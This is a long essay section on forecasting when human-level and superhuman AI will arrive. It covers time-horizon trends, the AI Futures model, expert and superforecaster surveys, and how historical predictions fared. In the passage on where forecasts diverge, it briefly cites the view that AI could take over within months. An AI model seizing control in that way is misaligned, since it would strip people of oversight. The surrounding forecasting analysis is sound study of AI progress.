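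Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from 2026, puts the gap between METR's suite and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and finds no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. It also reports horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The two analyses disagree by more than tenfold about ordinary company work, which may be partly because they count failures on vague requests differently. Both find that a single model can have very different horizons on different kinds of work. An arrival date based on one of these horizons applies to AI research only if AI research resembles the tasks used to measure that horizon.

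### The AI Futures model

Extending a trend line does not account for what causes the trend. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, tries to include the causes in a computer model. The model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and its milestones divide progress into three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model originally estimated the effective compute this requires by extending METR's trend, and adjusted the pace for changes in compute, labour and automation.
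2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
3. **Self-improvement.** The model follows AI through a system that at least matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and on to superintelligence. For the latter, the gap between the machine and the best person has to be twice the gap between the best person and the median professional.

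In some simulations the third stage takes months, while in others it loses speed and further progress has to wait for more chips. The outcome depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The date of the first milestone depends heavily on a few settings. If ten doublings of the horizon remain, they take 55 months at 5.5 months each and 40 months at 4 months each. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in early 2026. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

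The shape of the trend matters just as much. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40, and after 40 months the horizon is infinite. The modellers think some such acceleration is likely, because machines that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. Nobody can yet tell from the data how strong the acceleration is. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) listed this uncertainty among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In their method, the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, so if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast now, it will later make them 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast.

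Even one forecaster's uncertainty can span decades. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder. He moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

### The revision of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast within days of METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Each gives a probability between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50%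 chance of arriving before 2029.

They estimate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This is roughly what follows from METR's figures if the causes multiply, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
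|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

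The dates agree closely, but their agreement is weaker support than six separate studies would provide, because several of the methods depend on figures from one company and all of them assume that the recent acceleration is real. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the historical rate. The same calculation would then put AI's contribution at about 1.2, which the group assumes for last May in one version of its analysis.

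The last method in the table has a further problem, because its model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that then apparently happened. A forecaster can respond by keeping only the few simulations that got the event right or by concluding that the model is wrong. The group kept those simulations and also looked for errors in the model, but its analysis was preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

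thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters who changed their estimates were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI solved famous mathematical problems by combining persistence with ideas from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding,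 whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody knows why. This is a good reason to expect faster AI research, but it does not resolve the doubt about work that is hard to check.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, because AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

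The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption gives roughly 40%, though medians of a group don't multiply exactly. Without the assumption, the median date would therefore be later than 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's assessment.

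Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gave earlier dates. In late July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". For the first, a system must pass several tests of language, mathematics and game playing. The second has harder tests and also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. These extra requirements may explain the four-year gap, even if forecasters agree on how fast language models are improving.

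The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the event hardly changes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, question order may explain part of the gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Before answering the occupations question, respondents considered particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a priest or a kindergarten teacher will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

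The form of the question also matters, because respondents give later dates when a survey names a year and asks for the probability than when it names a probability and asks for the year. Someone asked for the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50% might answer 2045, yet give only a 35% chance when asked about 2045. The AI Futures Project takes such inconsistencies as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the date. Averaging thousands of answers removes individual quirks but not a bias that the question produces in everyone.

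### Combining several routes

Most of these methods follow one line of development, but superintelligence needs only one route to succeed. Suppose a forecaster gives larger learned systems a 30% chance of reaching it by some date, a new method of learning 20%, and whole brain emulation 5%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.95) \approx 0.47$$

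If they are fully dependent, so that the less likely routes succeed only when the most likely one does, the answer is 30%. The true chance should lie between these two figures, because the routes share some of their needs. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that chips will be plentiful, and the first two routes can't work without them. If plentiful chips give those routes chances of 60% and 40%, their overall chances are still 30% and 20%. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds is then about 41%.

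Having several possible routes also makes the median arrival date earlier. If two independent routes each have an even chance of succeeding by 2045, the chance that at least one has succeeded by then is 75%, so the combined median is before 2045. Evidence that one route will probably take until 2045 therefore doesn't show that superintelligence will take that long. But this calculation assumes the routes are independent. Scaling, reinforcement learning and AI-run research mostly depend on the same companies and chips, so treating them as three independent routes overstates the chance that at least one will succeed by a given date.

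### Where the decades come from

The forecasts contradict each other less than they appear to, because they concern different events, were made at different times and depend on different conditions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
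| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |
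| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Median 2116 | 2023 |

Arrival dates differ partly because forecasters define arrival differently. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives an even chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will be doing half of them within ten years of its invention. He could therefore accept 2034 for the invention and a date in the 2040s for its effect on offices. Other forecasts are about danger rather than ability. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. Such a takeover could happen before machines are better than people at every job.

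But definitions can't explain the largest gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Its standard is stricter than the Institute's, so if the two groups differed only in definitions, the Institute's date would be earlier, but it is more than twenty years later.

Much of that gap must come from their models of how progress works. A forecaster who expects AI research to speed itself up will think that if the first milestone is close, the rest are too, while one who expects each further step to need more chips, data or physical experiments may agree about 2027 and still put superintelligence decades later. Alexander calls the effect of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast, because nobody has seen what happens when researchers are abundant and compute is scarce. He gives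 a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2045.

The evidence is also in dispute. The Institute's panel made its forecasts before METR's findings at Anthropic, so some members may give earlier dates now. However, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI has contributed less than the November forecasts assume, and progress would slow when spending does. More detailed records of which tasks AI completes inside the companies could settle much of this dispute within a year, but they would do less to settle how far self-improvement goes afterwards.

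Many forecasts leave out the possibility that policy will slow AI development. For example, if a forecast gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, adding a 25% chance of a slowdown that lasts beyond that year lowers it to 45%, which moves the median past 2027.

The length of the delay depends on what people agree to. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for further research would add about 12 weeks over six models, while an international halt could add years. In early December thezvi reported that Anthropic's chief executive had set out what AI legislation should contain, and that OpenAI had suggested a measure that could help with pacing. The measure is perplexity, another way of stating a model's prediction error. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a pause. If governments took their advice, there could be no superhuman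 AI researcher by the end of 2027, even if the forecast had been right about the technology.

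## How predictions made before 2012 have fared

Many forecasts made between 1950 and 2011 gave dates that have now passed. Most of the famous ones were too early. A few forecasts were too late, and some people predicted the hardware correctly but were wrong about what it would be able to do.

### Turing's five-minute test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the usual modern version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine pretending to be a person, then has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about $10^9$ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. A machine meets this standard if interrogators take it for the human at least 30%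 of the time.

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that computers would play his imitation game well in about fifty years, and he expected programming to be the main difficulty. At the rate he wrote code himself, about sixty people would need the whole fifty years to write the program, so he suggested building a simple machine that could learn like a child and then teaching it.

Ordinary home computers had about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory in 2000, so storage was no obstacle, but no program came close to Turing's standard by then. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could put its odd answers down to youth and poor English.

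Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better test in 2025. Their 284 participants played five-minute games in which an interrogator questioned a person and a machine at the same time.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
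| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. It came true partly by the method he preferred, since the models learned from text, but they needed much more storage than he expected. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 6,500 times the billion bits he predicted.

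The standard is also fairly low. ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's statements into questions, came within seven points of it. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance in a test with no questions barred.

### What the first AI researchers promised

In a talk in November 1957, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four forecasts for the following ten years. They expected progress to come from programs that search for solutions using rules of thumb, as their own program had done to prove theorems in logic.

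| Forecast for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value | David Cope's program impressed some listeners with imitations of Bach from the 1980s on, but opinions differ |
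| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about them | Some are, such as ACT-R, but most are not |

The Robbins conjecture meets only half of the second forecast, because people had thought of the statement and the computer found the proof.

Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services and in work that requires adapting flexibly to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The literal claim was still badly wrong, but Simon's guess about which jobs would be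 hardest to automate has held up well.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He based this on programs that could already play games, do abstract mathematics and handle some ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s, when no machine had anything like general intelligence. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed a bolder forecast to him, which is still often repeated, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to disregard it, including that the journalist misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

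I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, gave several dates:

- **1959:** a useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so between about 1972 and 1989
- **1962:** an explosive development in science in 1978
- **1965:** an ultraintelligent machine probably before the end of the century
- **1970:** the same machine in about 1994, give or take ten years

In 1962 he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then mostly take more money, and that people could educate that machine and ask it to design its successor. All of his predicted dates have passed. Between 1959 and 1970 he moved his central date back by about 15 years, so by his own estimates the goal was further away in 1970 than in 1959.

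Muehlhauser thinks this kind of optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The AI boom of the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. He knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

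### Forecasts based on hardware and on copying the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{13}$ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast from ordinary Apple computers in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match it, but nobody knew how to make either of them think like a person. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, a forecast that remains open until 2038.

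Ray Kurzweil was less accurate about hardware. In 1999 he predicted that $1,000 would buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2020. The best graphics cards at that price in 2019 performed about $10^{14}$, even with low-precision arithmetic. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passed Turing's five-minute version in 2025, but the test in Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires hours of conversation.

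The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He named four possible routes: more powerful computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The forecast's loose wording makes it hard to judge, because a defender could argue that the means already existed by then and only needed scaling up.

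Shane Legg's forecast now looks the best of the group. In December 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that he was keeping his earlier estimate for human-level AGI, a skewed probability distribution with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He thought cheaper computing and more data would lead researchers to learning methods that could exploit them. His dates are close to several forecasts made in November 2026, though it is too early to tell whether they are right.

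Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told an audience in Oxford in July 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. He planned to build it from detailed biological data on individual cells. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. When the ten years ended in 2019, nobody had fully emulated even a worm.

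### Sceptics who were wrong

Hubert Dreyfus reported in 1965, two years before Simon and Newell's deadline, that no program could yet play even amateur chess. This was a fair criticism of their forecast, but people often misreport it as a claim that no computer could ever beat a ten-year-old. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT program, and AI researchers enjoyed retelling the story as if it had refuted him. His real mistake was to argue that a program would have too many possibilities to search unless it could home in on the few moves that matter, as he said human masters do. Deep Blue got around the problem by examining about 200 million positions a second.

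Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He is much less impressed by the librarian Mortimer Taube. Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires an intuition computers can't have, but millions of people now use machine translation every day.

Other skeptics made clearer predictions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong 18 years later. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, but AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players 19 years later.

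Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had one of the better records. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component has a simple function of its own, which is a good description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that simulated networks of neurons would probably bring nothing spectacular for a decade or two, and he was right about that too.

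### What early polls found

Not all early researchers were optimists. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at the adult human level. The AI pioneer Donald Michie published the results. About 27% of those who answered said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom give lower percentages, but theirs add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.)

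Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the typical answer in Michie's 1972 survey was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of most later surveys. Researchers evidently had not just said "twenty years" every year since the field began. However, the choice of answers was coarse, and someone who expected to wait 35 years might have ticked 50. The 20-year predictions expired in 1992 and the 50-year predictions in 2022, so only those who chose more than 50 years can still be right.

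At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer project, the audience voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) said never and another 50 said in more than 50 years. Only 6 said within 10 years, and they were wrong. "Every other aspect" is an extreme standard, which may explain some of the pessimism. On a related question, only 21% of voters thought people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

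People already interested in AGI gave earlier dates in smaller polls. At the 2009 AGI conference, the median estimates of 21 participants were 2030 for a machine that could pass an exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The 2030 estimate was several years too late, since language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. The 2040 estimate was also too late if a five-minute conversation is enough for the Turing test. At a 2011 conference in Oxford, the median of 35 replies was 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

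### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032, the year given a 50% probability, or the median of a survey. He left the date unchanged when a prediction concerned a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI.

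The results seemed to discredit the predictions. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Different people often gave dates fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory, sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions they could compare with the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory failed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of a revised version of the data, found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was ($r = -0.017$).

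The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had taken to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then compared four groups properly:

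| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ, though some of the groups are very small. Nobody can say yet which group was closest, so the difference doesn't show that the experts know more.

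### Who makes predictions, and which ones people record

AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and doubtful entries from the database, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. It also dated predictions differently from Armstrong, whose method treats "within about 100 years" as a date 50 years away, while AI Impacts recorded the full 100. The median date by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2037.

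Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far away as those made after, but all six made before 1980 gave a time shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$). This fits the view that the field's founders were unusually optimistic and their successors less so. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because Muehlhauser counts 46 of the 65 predictions as coming from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

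A collection of published predictions will probably lean towards early dates even if nobody in it is unreasonable. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People are more likely to publish a surprising opinion, and a machine expected in ten years is more alarming than one expected in a hundred. Collectors also tend to miss denials. For example, the database counted Kurzweil's side of his bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. Surveys avoid most of these problems, and their medians were somewhat less than a decade later than those of public statements by similar people.

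Optimists are also more likely to join the field. In predictions made since 2000, the median date given by AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median given by other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could make predictions too early by decades. That estimate is close to an upper limit because it treats most of the gap as bias, and AGI researchers might also know something that others don't.

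### What missed dates can show about a new forecast

All 15 forecasts failed because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Until someone builds it, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, however careful its author was, and the longer forecasts that might turn out to be right can't be counted yet. After 15 failures out of 15, a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives the next forecast a 1 in 17 chance of being right. But that rule assumes that each failure is a separate test, and these failures shared a single cause.

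The record is much better evidence of overconfidence than of a general bias toward early dates. In 1959 Good gave a range that ended only 30 years ahead, and the true date lay outside it. Sceptics who thought computers would need another century to master Go were just as far off in the other direction. Forecasters should therefore widen their range of dates in both directions, not simply move every date later.

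If a forecast rests on the personal judgement of someone who joined the field because they expected quick success, it seems sensible to move its date several years later. This correction applies less to a forecast calculated from public measurements, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between predicting steady work and predicting insights. Engineers had kept chips improving for decades, so further improvement was a reasonable bet, but nobody could predict when a new idea would come. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed was probably not about to be found, and 14 years later a mathematician working with Claude announced one.

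Moravec's forecast is the most useful precedent for forecasts made in 2026, because the trend he relied on continued but human-level thinking didn't follow. METR's time horizons measure useful work much more closely than operations per second do, but forecasters who extrapolate from them run a similar risk, because the test tasks leave out part of what research requires.

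## How predictions made since 2012 have fared

Most forecasts of human-level AI made since 2012 are for years that haven't arrived, so we can't judge them yet. But we can see whether researchers have moved their dates earlier or later, and check their shorter-range predictions.

### Survey medians

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and obtained an overall median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most professions as well as a typical person. The median was 2040 among participants in the AGI conferences, 2048 among those from the philosophy conference, and 2050 among both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. The groups disagreed much more about the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. The median AGI participant said 90% and the median top-cited author 50%, so the overall figure of 75% depends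 heavily on the more enthusiastic AGI participants.

AI Impacts has since run four surveys using its stricter definition of HLMI. Researchers answered the fourth in December 2024, but the group published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the medians for all four in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | What HLMI has to do | Median date | Years away |
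|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | The same | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | The same | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait shrank by 27 years. Eight of those years were time that had passed, and the other 19 came from respondents forecasting an earlier date. The forecast date moved only 2 years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2024 respondents expected the stricter kind of machine at about the date the 2012–13 respondents had given for the looser kind, so opinion has probably moved further than those two dates suggest.

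AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers to the latest survey. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found its sample through academic publications and those companies now publish less. The forecast date also still depends on how the question is worded. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2098. That date has moved earlier too, from 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

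Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates may mean that researchers react too slowly to new evidence, because someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. This is only weak evidence, though, since three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

The 2012–13 answers about routes have proved less accurate than the dates. Any verdict is provisional, because no machine meets even the looser definition of HLMI, but most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. Respondents ranked these three options fourth to sixth, behind cognitive science, cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience, although the neural network AlexNet had won an important image recognition contest just before Müller and Bostrom sent their first invitations. A third of respondents picked methods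 nobody knew yet, and they were partly right, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer until 2017. Nearly half of the AGI participants chose whole brain emulation, which has contributed almost nothing so far. Yet the same group gave the earliest median date, and later surveys have moved towards earlier dates, so forecasters can apparently have a reasonable idea of the date even when they are wrong about the route.

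### Milestones from the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and enough time has passed to score some of them.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57, 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Language models, by 2023 |
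| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Late: robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | Late: no robot could do it in 2025 |

The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems were already public, so the model may have had some indirect help. Respondents also expected that it would take until about 2059 for a machine to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. The mathematical manuscripts of 2026 may already meet that standard, if mathematicians accept enough of them.

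The two late milestones both require handling physical objects. This is the pattern that Moravec and Mitchell described, but the respondents did not anticipate it, and their forecasts were too early for some tasks and too late for others. One of their longer forecasts, still unresolved, gave a median of about 88 years, or 2104, for machines to take over the job of an AI researcher. Many forecasters now give much earlier dates.

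### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. Some questions were about benchmarks, and one was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened.

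| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

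The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on these four questions, although they too were surprised. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters usually expect things to change slowly, and that habit works badly in a field that is changing fast. In an earlier contest, in 2021, forecasters working with the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH to reach 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by 2025, but it reached 50% by mid-2022.

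One long-range question put to the Institute's later panel of experts may be resolved early. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. If the proof announced in November 2026 counts as the work of AI, that should raise our confidence in the first group somewhat, because it gave the event 2.7 times the probability that the second did. It wouldn't refute the second group, which still gave the event a 30% chance.

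### Forecasts for 2025

More optimistic forecasters have made different mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 about where AI would stand a year later. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
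|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
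| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain that last error. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty marking in problems that make up at least 16% of the set, so a model that hadn't seen the answers may have been unable to reach the predicted 88%.

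The biggest surprise was revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even someone who expected the correct figure of $6.4 billion to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the contest, graded her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had also somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

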